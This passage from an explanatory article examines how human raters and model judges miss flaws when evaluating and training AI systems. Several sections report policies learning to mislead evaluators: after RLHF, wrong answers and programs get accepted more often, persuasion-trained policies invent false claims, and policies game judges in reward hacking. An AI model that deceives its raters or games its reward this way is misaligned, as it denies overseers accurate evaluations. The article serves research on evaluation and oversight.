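On sentences the AI got wrong, people who saw the fuller display did significantly worse than people without help, which is evidence of over-reliance. Showing just the AI's verdict and its confidence also caused over-reliance. People who saw only search results and evidence were right on 64.0% of those sentences, compared with 61.5% for people without help, but the difference could easily be chance.

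The fuller display therefore made people's errors more like the AI's, as Sonnet's suggestions did in the study by Shi and colleagues. Evidence can correct a person without giving her a conclusion. It can still mislead her if the AI's search missed an important source, but she can read the quotations and disagree.

Another display gave one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. The text was twice as long as in any other version, which may have put raters off.

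The best form of assistance also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Sending them the doubtful sentences still helped, bringing overall accuracy to 90.3%, but showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and the display with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tested an assistant on beginners might keep using it after it had stopped helping.

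### When the judge is confidently wrong

Routing by confidence sends people only the sentences that the AI doubts, so they can't correct its confident errors. In the DeepMind study, these made up 125 of the AI's 236 errors. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. When evidence-assisted people judged those sentences, confident errors made up roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained.

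Simply sending more sentences to people wouldn't solve this. On the 1,638 sentences the AI judged confidently, the majority of people was right about 82% of the time and the AI about 92%. Giving people the final say on these would fix some of the AI's errors but add many more of their own. A developer would do better to check a sentence more closely when people and the AI disagree, but she would have to pay people to judge sentences that the AI usually gets right.

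The problem is worse for a blind spot such as missing an invented trial. A judge that has learned to favor detailed references may pick the answer that cites the trial every time. All 50 runs would then agree, giving a confidence of 100%. Repeating the question measures the judge's consistency, which is a useful guide to accuracy only if the judge tends to give varying answers when it is wrong.

Using another judge as the fallback costs less than using a person. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with cascades, in which a cheap decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to an ordinary judge. A cascade is more accurate than the fallback alone only if the first model keeps enough verdicts that it gets right and the fallback would get wrong. There were few such verdicts because the ordinary judges repeated almost all of Jev's most confident errors.

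Even with thresholds chosen after seeing the human labels, the cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive fallback judges didn't help, and the largest gain with them was 1.7 points. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that cascades mainly save money. In the DeepMind study, people working without assistance added only 1.6 points, so a human fallback doesn't necessarily produce a large gain either. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but both approaches are limited because the fallback never sees the cases the first judge doesn't pass on.

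### Choosing which preference pairs people should label

A developer building a preference dataset can also have people label some pairs and a model label the rest. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied which pairs should go to people, using the kind of mixed training set that Miranda and colleagues had proposed in 2025.

Their method uses other models to estimate where the labelling model is likely to be wrong. If the labelling model gives a probability p that a person will prefer answer A, and three larger models give an average probability μ, the expected benefit of asking the person is

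μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Suppose the labelling model puts the probability at 5%. If the larger models put it at 90%, the score is about 0.81, so the pair is a strong candidate for human review. If the labelling model is undecided at 50%, the score is 0.25, whatever the others predict. The method can therefore catch confident errors that the labelling model's own confidence would hide. But if all the models put the probability at 5%, the score is only about 0.05, so the pair goes to the bottom of the list and will probably never reach a person, even if all the models are wrong.

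Ding and colleagues also gave priority to individuals whose preferences the model predicted badly, and to a group that the developer could designate. This helps protect minority views, which a majority vote can discard. Policies trained entirely on correct labels predicted preferences better than those trained entirely on model labels, and policies trained with human labels on 20% of the pairs closed 75% to 86% of that gap. They also did better than policies trained with human labels on randomly chosen pairs.

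In this part of the study, profiles with synthetic preferences stood in for people, and the researchers treated those preferences as correct by definition. The experiment therefore shows how to spend a limited budget on learning what people prefer, but it cannot test whether they overlooked a flaw.

#### A small number of people behind a large dataset

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) applied a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. Over about nine months, fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, fully verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and models curated tens of millions more. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the human effort.

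This is good evidence that a small amount of careful human work can be more useful than many cheap labels. It also means that a few people's habits can influence millions of verdicts. Annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Five minutes may be enough to look up a clinical trial, but 10 seconds is not. If the annotators tended to accept references without checking them, automatic curation based on their decisions could spread that habit through the rest of the dataset.

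### A model that shows people what they missed

People can also make the final judgment while a model looks for faults. In an early test of this approach, OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4 to criticize other models' answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it mainly on computer code.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, using the inserted bugs as reference labels, so they could tell when a persuasive critique had missed the main problem. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

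CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per task. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred a model's critique to a person's 63% of the time. The researchers thought some people could probably outperform the model, but these contractors came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data.

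Human raters had called some answers in that training data "flawless", and most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT found a problem with one of them, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

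The gap is strong evidence that the critic found failures another person would usually have missed, but the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT picked out, and reviewers who had read its critique may sometimes have accepted a convincing but mistaken objection. McAleese and colleagues don't report checking these verdicts against independent reference labels.

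CriticGPT also raised many false alarms, inventing bugs and complaining about trivial matters much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust the length of the critiques, but didn't know which balance between real and imaginary bugs would produce the best training data. In the other 76% of "flawless" answers with a reported problem, the contractor saw no reason to lower the rating by much.

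Having a person edit the critique reduced these false alarms. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented problems. The contractors started from the model's list and often deleted comments but less often added their own, so they were more useful for filtering the list than for finding what the model had missed.

That difference matters in the example of the 1,000 flawed outputs. Suppose a critic catches the same flaws as the judge, and people accept its criticism on 80% of the 185 flaws that it catches and they would have missed. If they also keep looking for flaws themselves, 152 get through. If they only check the critic's list, the 85 flaws that the critic misses but they would have caught also get through, for a total of 237. Both numbers are lower than the 300 that people miss alone, but much of the benefit depends on people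 continuing to search beyond the list.

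## What happens when a model is trained on the verdicts

The miss rates so far apply to a fixed batch of outputs, but developers also use verdicts to train models. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including flawed answers that score highly because no rater notices the flaw. The miss rate after training can therefore be much higher than the one measured before it.

### Choosing the best of n answers

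Best-of-n selection shows the effect without any training. A policy writes n answers to a prompt, raters score them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 20% of the answers contain a serious flaw. If human raters miss 30% of these, as in the earlier example, 6% of all answers have an undetected flaw. If a judge also checks every answer, and a flag from either the human rater or the judge is enough to reject it, together they miss 11.5% of the flaws, or 2.3% of all answers.

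Suppose also that an answer with a missed flaw outscores every sound answer, as it might if an invented trial makes medical advice look better supported. The developer then keeps a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n has a missed flaw. If u is the share of answers with one, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − u)^n

| Answers per prompt | People alone (u = 6%) | People and a judge (u = 2.3%) |
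|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 22% | 9% |
| 16 | 63% | 31% |
| 64 | 98% | 77% |

The judge prevents more than 60% of the failures when the policy writes one answer, but only about a fifth when the policy writes 64. Adding the judge delays the effect but doesn't remove it, since choosing from 43 answers with the judge is as risky as choosing from 16 without it.

The result is very different if answers with missed flaws score the same as sound ones. The winner is then a random draw from the unflagged answers, so it has a missed flaw about 7% of the time with people alone and 2.8% of the time with the judge, whether the policy writes 16 answers or 64. If answers with missed flaws score lower than sound ones, selection removes nearly all of them. The danger therefore depends on whether the feature that hides a flaw also makes the answer more appealing. An invented trial does both, whereas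 a wrong date may go unnoticed without adding to the answer's appeal.

Training can do more damage than selection because it also raises u. A policy rewarded for answers with invented trials will write more such answers.

### Training on human feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong outputs harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Readers with no time limit provided the reference labels for the questions, and a full set of tests provided them for the programs. People with relevant experience judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

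| What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Rise in overall approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: predicted human verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Stories: predicted votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

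The programming reward imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people and only 0.49 between people and actual correctness. By the usual standard of agreement, the reward was a good substitute for a human rater. But after training, wrong programs could pass every test the raters wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

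As a control, the researchers also rewarded true correctness. The policies then became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

#### A dispute about the stories

The story results are weaker evidence than they seem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never saw the story. The training code also cut the policy's copy of the story so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A policy can't learn to answer correctly from such examples, though it can learn to sound correct.

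Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full story, a newer policy and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

They didn't repeat the human judgments or retrain the programming policy, although they point out that the code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment exaggerates how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. The rerun supports this argument.

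The original result is still a useful example of training on a judge that lacks the necessary evidence, like a rater who can't look up a clinical trial. Developers can't always supply that evidence as easily as Chandna and colleagues did.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes policies that were rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. In one test with a stubborn listener, a policy invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. After those 100 steps, the policy used false information in nearly every game with a stubborn listener, compared with 73% of games with a neutral one.

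### When people score the result

The best-known evidence that model judges can replace people in training comes from Google. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some policies on human preferences and others on the preferences of PaLM 2, one of Google's main language models at the time. Human raters compared these policies with a starting model trained on neither set of preferences.

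| Measure | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people had no clear preference between models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels, for either summaries or helpfulness. Both wrote longer answers, which can impress raters, but they still beat the starting model after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

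This is good evidence that AI feedback can produce a model that people like as much as one trained on human feedback. It can't show whether the two models have the same undetected failures, because people did all the scoring. If both models had learned to invent supporting details and the raters didn't check them, both would have scored well. The comparison of training methods in *AlpacaFarm* has the same limit.

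Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels, but this was no better than human labels alone. They think other ways of combining them might work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, describes newer work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and proves that the result can recover human preferences. That would correct a judge's own biases, but not mistakes that people also make, because those mistakes are part of the preferences being recovered.

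### Training on a judge when the answers are known

Mathematics problems allow measurements that human scoring can't provide. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies to solve school mathematics problems, using a model judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter policy trained separately with each of five judges. Its accuracy before training was 33%.

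| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Each judge stayed the same throughout training, so its miss rate rose only because the policy's answers changed. A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B beforehand would have found them about equally good at rejecting wrong answers, but by the end of training their miss rates differed by 13 points.

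Many of the answers the judge accepted look like ordinary mistakes. One, from a larger policy trained on Qwen2.5-7B, is for a problem in which Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The solution gets each number right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41.

Some of the lack of progress came from the short training rather than from the judges. When Wang based the reward on true labels instead of verdicts, the small policy's accuracy still didn't clearly improve, but it didn't collapse as it did with the weakest judges. A policy three times as large gained about 5 points when trained on true labels and at most 4 when trained on any judge's verdicts.

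Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when models were trained on their own verdicts. On the same kind of mathematics problem, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, the judge must have accepted at least 92% of the wrong answers. The experiment restricted the models' reasoning, which probably kept accuracy unusually low. Zhou also points out that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so for a policy that is right 95% of the time, the gap can be at most five percentage points.

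These experiments measured judges rather than people, so they don't test Wen and colleagues' finding that human raters became easier to mislead. But they show the same change in a judge, without the missing story that complicates the earlier result.

#### Tests that don't predict training

A judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to how a model trained on its verdicts will turn out. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a much larger one. Some reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in their agreement with the large judge on a fixed test. Yet when policies were trained on the judges that didn't reason, their rewards from those judges kept rising while their scores from the large judge began to fall.

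Policies trained on the reasoning judges' verdicts also scored well with the large judge. These scores don't prove that the outputs were good, because training can lead a policy to produce worthless outputs that even judges stronger than the one used in training rate highly.

Training can also produce failures that the judge misses but any person would notice. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an experimental branch of the model trained on a helpfulness judge that had never been checked against human preferences in Indian languages. The share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% when the model was supposed to write in English, and it often copied the original Indian-language text instead. Mixing in tasks with automatically checked answers, at 30% of the total, didn't fix the problem, partly because too many of those tasks were trivial or impossible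 for the model.

Other developers have had more success with rewards that combine a judge's verdicts with fixed rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that its policy could exploit the judge's biases and that the rules provided a stable anchor. However, the rules protect only the aspects of the output that they can check.

### Which errors spread to new questions

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that accepting a wrong answer is the most harmful error in training, since it rewards the policy for being wrong. But rejecting good answers can also do lasting damage.

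Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges saw no reference answers, and the researchers made them strict enough to discourage guessing.

One Llama model was trained on 750 questions. It correctly answered 12 that asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had known and that weren't in the training questions. It still knew most of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

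To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a copy of another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The model refused questions about 31% of the unseen former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss as a single judge, because the judges shared a tendency to reject these answers. Overall accuracy and the share of questions refused would not have revealed the problem, since a grader that rejected answers at random produced similar totals.

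Wrong rejections that follow no pattern also affect a model trained on them, by making it generally reluctant to answer. On another set of questions, a grader that matched answers against a short list of accepted ones rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, across all kinds of question. A Llama model trained on these verdicts refused to answer 70% of new questions.

By contrast, when a grader accepted wrong answers without a pattern, models hardly learned to exploit this on new questions. The researchers built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The trained models learned those answers, so the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions, it accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

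In Wang's experiment, the ability to get wrong answers accepted did carry over to new problems. The Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted 91% of the small policy's answers to unseen problems after training, up from 57%, although fewer were correct. The ability probably carried over because a worked solution has a style and an argument that the policy can reuse, whereas the name of a capital has neither. Yue and Vance found that the effects of rewarding an answer's form spread easily. Training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A preference for detailed references would probably spread in the same way, but they didn't test open-ended writing.

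### When the judge and the policy are related

A judge from the policy's own family isn't necessarily easier to mislead. Wang's policies were Qwen models, but they misled Qwen2.5-7B less than judges of similar size from two other families. Qwen2.5-7B was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Within each family, the policy misled the larger judge less. A judge's accuracy evidently mattered more here than its relationship to the policy, although mathematics leaves less room than open-ended writing for the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured.

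The usual check is to have a judge from another family score the finished model. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) did this because its policy for caregiving conversations and the judge that supplied the rewards were both Qwen models. It compared the Qwen judge's scores with those of a DeepSeek model. Such a check can reveal a bias peculiar to one family, but it can miss errors that all the judges accept. In Zhou's experiment, wrong answers that a Qwen policy learned to write also passed Llama and Gemma judges. Requiring approval from judges in all three families still let through 55% of these wrong answers. Training directly on the combined verdict didn't solve the problem either.

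#### A model that rewards itself

The judge and the policy are most closely related when the policy judges its own outputs. Some developers use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, as in one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026). Others, such as DeepSeek, update the judge along with the policy, so the model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones.

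*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which gives theoretical guarantees for this kind of training, studies a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Under a standard training rule, each round then raises every answer's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the power is 2 and a model gives the first of two possible answers with 60% probability. That probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The calculation is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, so self-reward makes a model that is usually right more consistent, but also more certain of its mistakes.

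Yue and Vance saw both effects in a related method. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this worked as well as training on the correct answers, and the models still answered about nine in ten of the former capitals they had known. The method did worst for a Qwen model on one set of trivia questions. The model was so overconfident that when 29 of the 32 samples agreed on an answer, it was right only half the time. The researchers had to raise the threshold to 27 to match training on the correct answers, and they needed some correct answers to find that threshold.

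A model can also improve while its judgment slowly gets worse. In *RLSR* (2025), a Qwen model trained on its own verdicts got steadily better at solving integrals, even though it gradually accepted more of its wrong solutions. It accepted only about 10% of them at first, whereas Zhou's judge must have started at 65% or more. Checking an integral by differentiating it is usually easier than finding it, so the model probably judged solutions better than it wrote them. A model has no comparable way to check from memory whether a clinical trial was invented.

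## Finding failures that neither people nor judges report

In the example of the 1,000 flawed outputs, people and the judge both miss 115. A real developer wouldn't know that, because she would see only three counts: 615 flaws that both caught, 85 that only people caught and 185 that only the judge caught. Those counts would be the same if both had missed no flaws or 5,000.

Adding raters may catch some of the unreported flaws, but any that the whole group misses still won't appear in its verdicts. Repeating the ratings doesn't help either because, as Elangovan and colleagues noted, agreement measures aren't designed to detect repeated errors.

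### Estimating what both raters missed

Software inspectors can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many bugs two reviewers have both missed. They borrowed it from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

The judge caught 800 flaws, and people also caught 615 of those, or 77%. If people catch 77% of all flaws, their 700 catches imply a total of about 911:

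estimated total = caught by people × caught by the judge / caught by both = 700 × 800 / 615 ≈ 911

People and the judge have found 885 flaws between them, so an estimated 26 remain. The true number is 115. The estimate is too low because the same flaws are easy for both to find, so people catch 77% of the flaws that the judge catches but only 70% of all flaws.

The table repeats the calculation for the three error correlations used earlier, with the same miss rates.

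| Error correlation | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 940 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 885 | 26 | 115 |
| 0.7 | 688 | 812 | 2 | 188 |

The method works when people's errors and judges' errors are independent. As the errors become more correlated, the estimated number of unseen flaws falls while the actual number grows, so a larger shared blind spot would make a developer more confident.

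She could try a separate estimate for each kind of flaw. In the earlier mix of 200 invented references and 800 visible flaws, people catch 20 of the references, the judge catches 40 and both catch 4. The formula then gives 20 × 40 / 4 = 200, which is correct. But if both had caught two, the estimate would have been 400, and if both had caught eight, it would have been 100. Separate estimates also can't recover a kind of flaw that neither rater ever catches, because it doesn't appear in any of the counts. More raters would let her study how their errors correlate on the flaws somebody found, but she would still have to assume the same pattern for the flaws nobody found.

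### Quality or presentation

Preference verdicts have a similar gap. Suppose a judge prefers detailed answers to terse ones 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of one point in the reward formula. The detailed answers may be one point better, or they may be no better and the judge adds a point for detail. Any split of that point between quality and bias predicts the same verdicts.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that if each answer has a fixed level of detail, no number of comparisons can show how much of a judge's preference for detailed answers is bias and how much reflects quality. When they checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about that split. Statistical corrections for verbosity bias of the kind they studied therefore assume that detail and quality are unrelated.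 The correction helped where this was roughly true, but on two datasets where it wasn't, it wrongly reduced the credit given to better answers.

Xu and colleagues describe two solutions. A developer can use a few trusted labels to test whether the correction brings the judge's ratings closer to those labels. Or she can show the judge a terse and a detailed version of the same content, so that any preference must come from the presentation. This second test would show whether the judge rewards detail, but it wouldn't reveal an invented trial that both versions cite.

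### Tasks with checkable answers

The simplest outside evidence comes from questions whose answers a program can check. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences between models' styles.

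With the better of two prompts, GPT-4o picked the right answer in 56.6% of the pairs, which the researchers describe as just slightly better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge had to be right in both orders, or right in one and undecided in the other, and a judge that chose between the two answers at random each time would have scored 25%. Still, GPT-4o failed on over two-fifths of the pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

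Scores have risen since, though it's hard to say how far. The highest score on Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a page that collects published results, is 84.2%, for DeepSeek-V3 in January 2026. The page lists only DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the best current judges may well do better. A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench, MT-Bench and RewardBench, and found that a judge's rank could change by up to 14 places between tests.

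Judges tended to fail on problems they couldn't solve. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions when asked directly, close to its score as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks. The two scores matched less closely within individual subjects. Claude solved 88% of the programming problems but judged 64% of the programming pairs correctly, while GPT-4o did better at judging mathematics answers than at solving the problems. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude's own answers, Claude's score as a judge fell to 44.8%.

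These tests can catch an error that people and judges both miss, because the label doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error. But they cover only what the program checks. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct, and no program can grade a letter to German staff in the same way.

### Reference answers, audits and outcomes

When no program can check an answer, an expert can write a reference answer for the judge to compare it with. A reference answer greatly reduced GPT-4's mistakes on the ten mathematics questions, but it doesn't always help. *AgentJudgeBench* has judges assess 3,808 tasks in which a model must call software tools correctly. Without the correct solution to compare against, every judge levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on hard tasks, regardless of size. Supplying the correct solution sometimes made the verdicts worse, whereas a structured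 rubric improved them by up to 6.5 points. Perhaps some judges marked down valid solutions that differed from the one they were given, as the judges of the cultural riddles did.

A reference answer also contains only what its writer knew, and some reference labels don't come from experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 collections of code. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with those labels is partly agreement between models. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only the agreement rate wouldn't know.

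An audit measures a shared blind spot more directly. The developer draws a random sample of outputs that both people and the judge passed, and has experts examine them slowly, looking up every reference and running every program. In the batch of 10,000 outputs, 8,366 pass both raters, and 115 of those are flawed. An audit of 300 would find about four, from which the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that between roughly 30 and 280 flawed outputs had passed both raters. That range is wide, but it contains the true number. The method works even if the two raters' errors aren't independent, as long as the experts catch the flaws.

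Audits are hard to keep up to date. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of business experts would have produced different numbers. As they lose access to the original experts, adding newer models to the comparison becomes less feasible without repeating the whole study.

Later outcomes can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. If a works council takes the company to court, the omission in the staff proposal becomes obvious. But outcomes may take a year to appear and may have other causes, and some failures never affect them. For example, a patient who follows sound medical advice may recover even if the answer supported that advice with an invented trial.

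### How many reference labels a judge can save

Because audits are expensive, developers want to replace most reference labels with judge verdicts. The verdicts alone can be misleading even when the judge is fairly accurate. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) replaced the answer key of a multiple-choice exam with Llama-3-70B's answers, 79% of which were right. The ranking of the ten leading models changed considerably, because a better model loses marks whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. They also show that with an agreement rate of r, the judge's average score for a model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, only models more than 30 points apart are certain to be ranked correctly.

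A small set of reference labels can remove this bias. The developer takes the average of the judge's verdicts on a large number of answers and adds the average correction on the answers that have labels:

estimate = average verdict + average of (label − verdict)

This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right result on average however poor the judge is. With a poor judge, though, the corrections vary so much that the verdicts add little. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels, and the developer weights the verdicts in the best way, using them is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by

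1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better in this setting. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts match the labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, a judge can at most halve the number of labels a developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

Many judges fall well short of this limit. The table shows three judges of a model that is right 90% of the time. Each judge agrees with the labels on 90% of answers, so it makes 100 errors per 1,000.

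| The judge's 100 errors | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers | 556 |
| It rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 802 |
| It accepts all 100 wrong answers | 1,000 |

The judge in the bottom row approves everything, so its verdicts are worthless despite the 90% agreement. Some real judges are close to this. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a post from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Majority voting among judges helped only slightly, so the centre proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output.

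The limit of two applies only when each answer is simply right or wrong, the labelled answers are a random sample, and, most importantly, the judge is no more accurate than the model. For judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by a factor of up to four. Such a judge is realistic when checking is much easier than answering, as with integrals, or when the model under evaluation is old and weak. In their tests with yes-or-no verdicts on the exam and on MT-Bench, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

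The proof doesn't depend on the judge being a language model, so it also applies to crowd workers. If their majority vote is less accurate than the model they rate, their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts

Another way to use a small set of labels is to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error. The judge in the running example catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In the batch of 10,000 it flags 1,250, or 12.5%. The failure rate follows from these three numbers:

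failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the raw average needs such a correction. An imperfect judge generally overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time scores 55%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 83%.

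A small set of labels gives only a rough idea of the judge's error rates. If people label 50 outputs and find five failures, of which the judge caught four, its true catch rate could easily be 60% or 90%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) first use the labelled outputs to set a plausible range for the catch rate and another for the false-alarm rate. In this example, the range for the catch rate would be roughly 52% to 89%, and with ten times as many labels in the same proportions it would narrow to about 72% to 85%. They then look for the failure rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate that together best explain all the human labels and judge verdicts, while keeping the judge's two rates within their ranges.

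The ranges keep the calculation from producing implausible rates for the judge when there are few labels, but the estimate may be slightly biased if a true rate lies outside its range. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods that also combine labels and verdicts. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

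Shen and colleagues define a failure as whatever the expensive label marks as one, and give a human expert as their example of where that label comes from. Suppose the human raters in the running example supply the labels, and assume for simplicity that they never reject a sound output. They mark 700 of the 10,000 outputs as failures. The judge flagged 615 of those, so its catch rate appears to be 87.9%. Its other 635 flags count as false alarms, although 185 of them are real flaws that people missed, and its false-alarm rate appears to be 6.8%. The corrected failure rate is then

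(12.5% − 6.8%) / (87.9% − 6.8%) ≈ 7%

The true rate is 10%. The correction works perfectly, so it reproduces the human figure of 7%, which leaves out the failures people miss. More labels of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of the 7%.

Even an accurate correction changes only the overall rate. It doesn't identify which outputs failed, so it can't fix the verdicts used in training.

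### Planting errors

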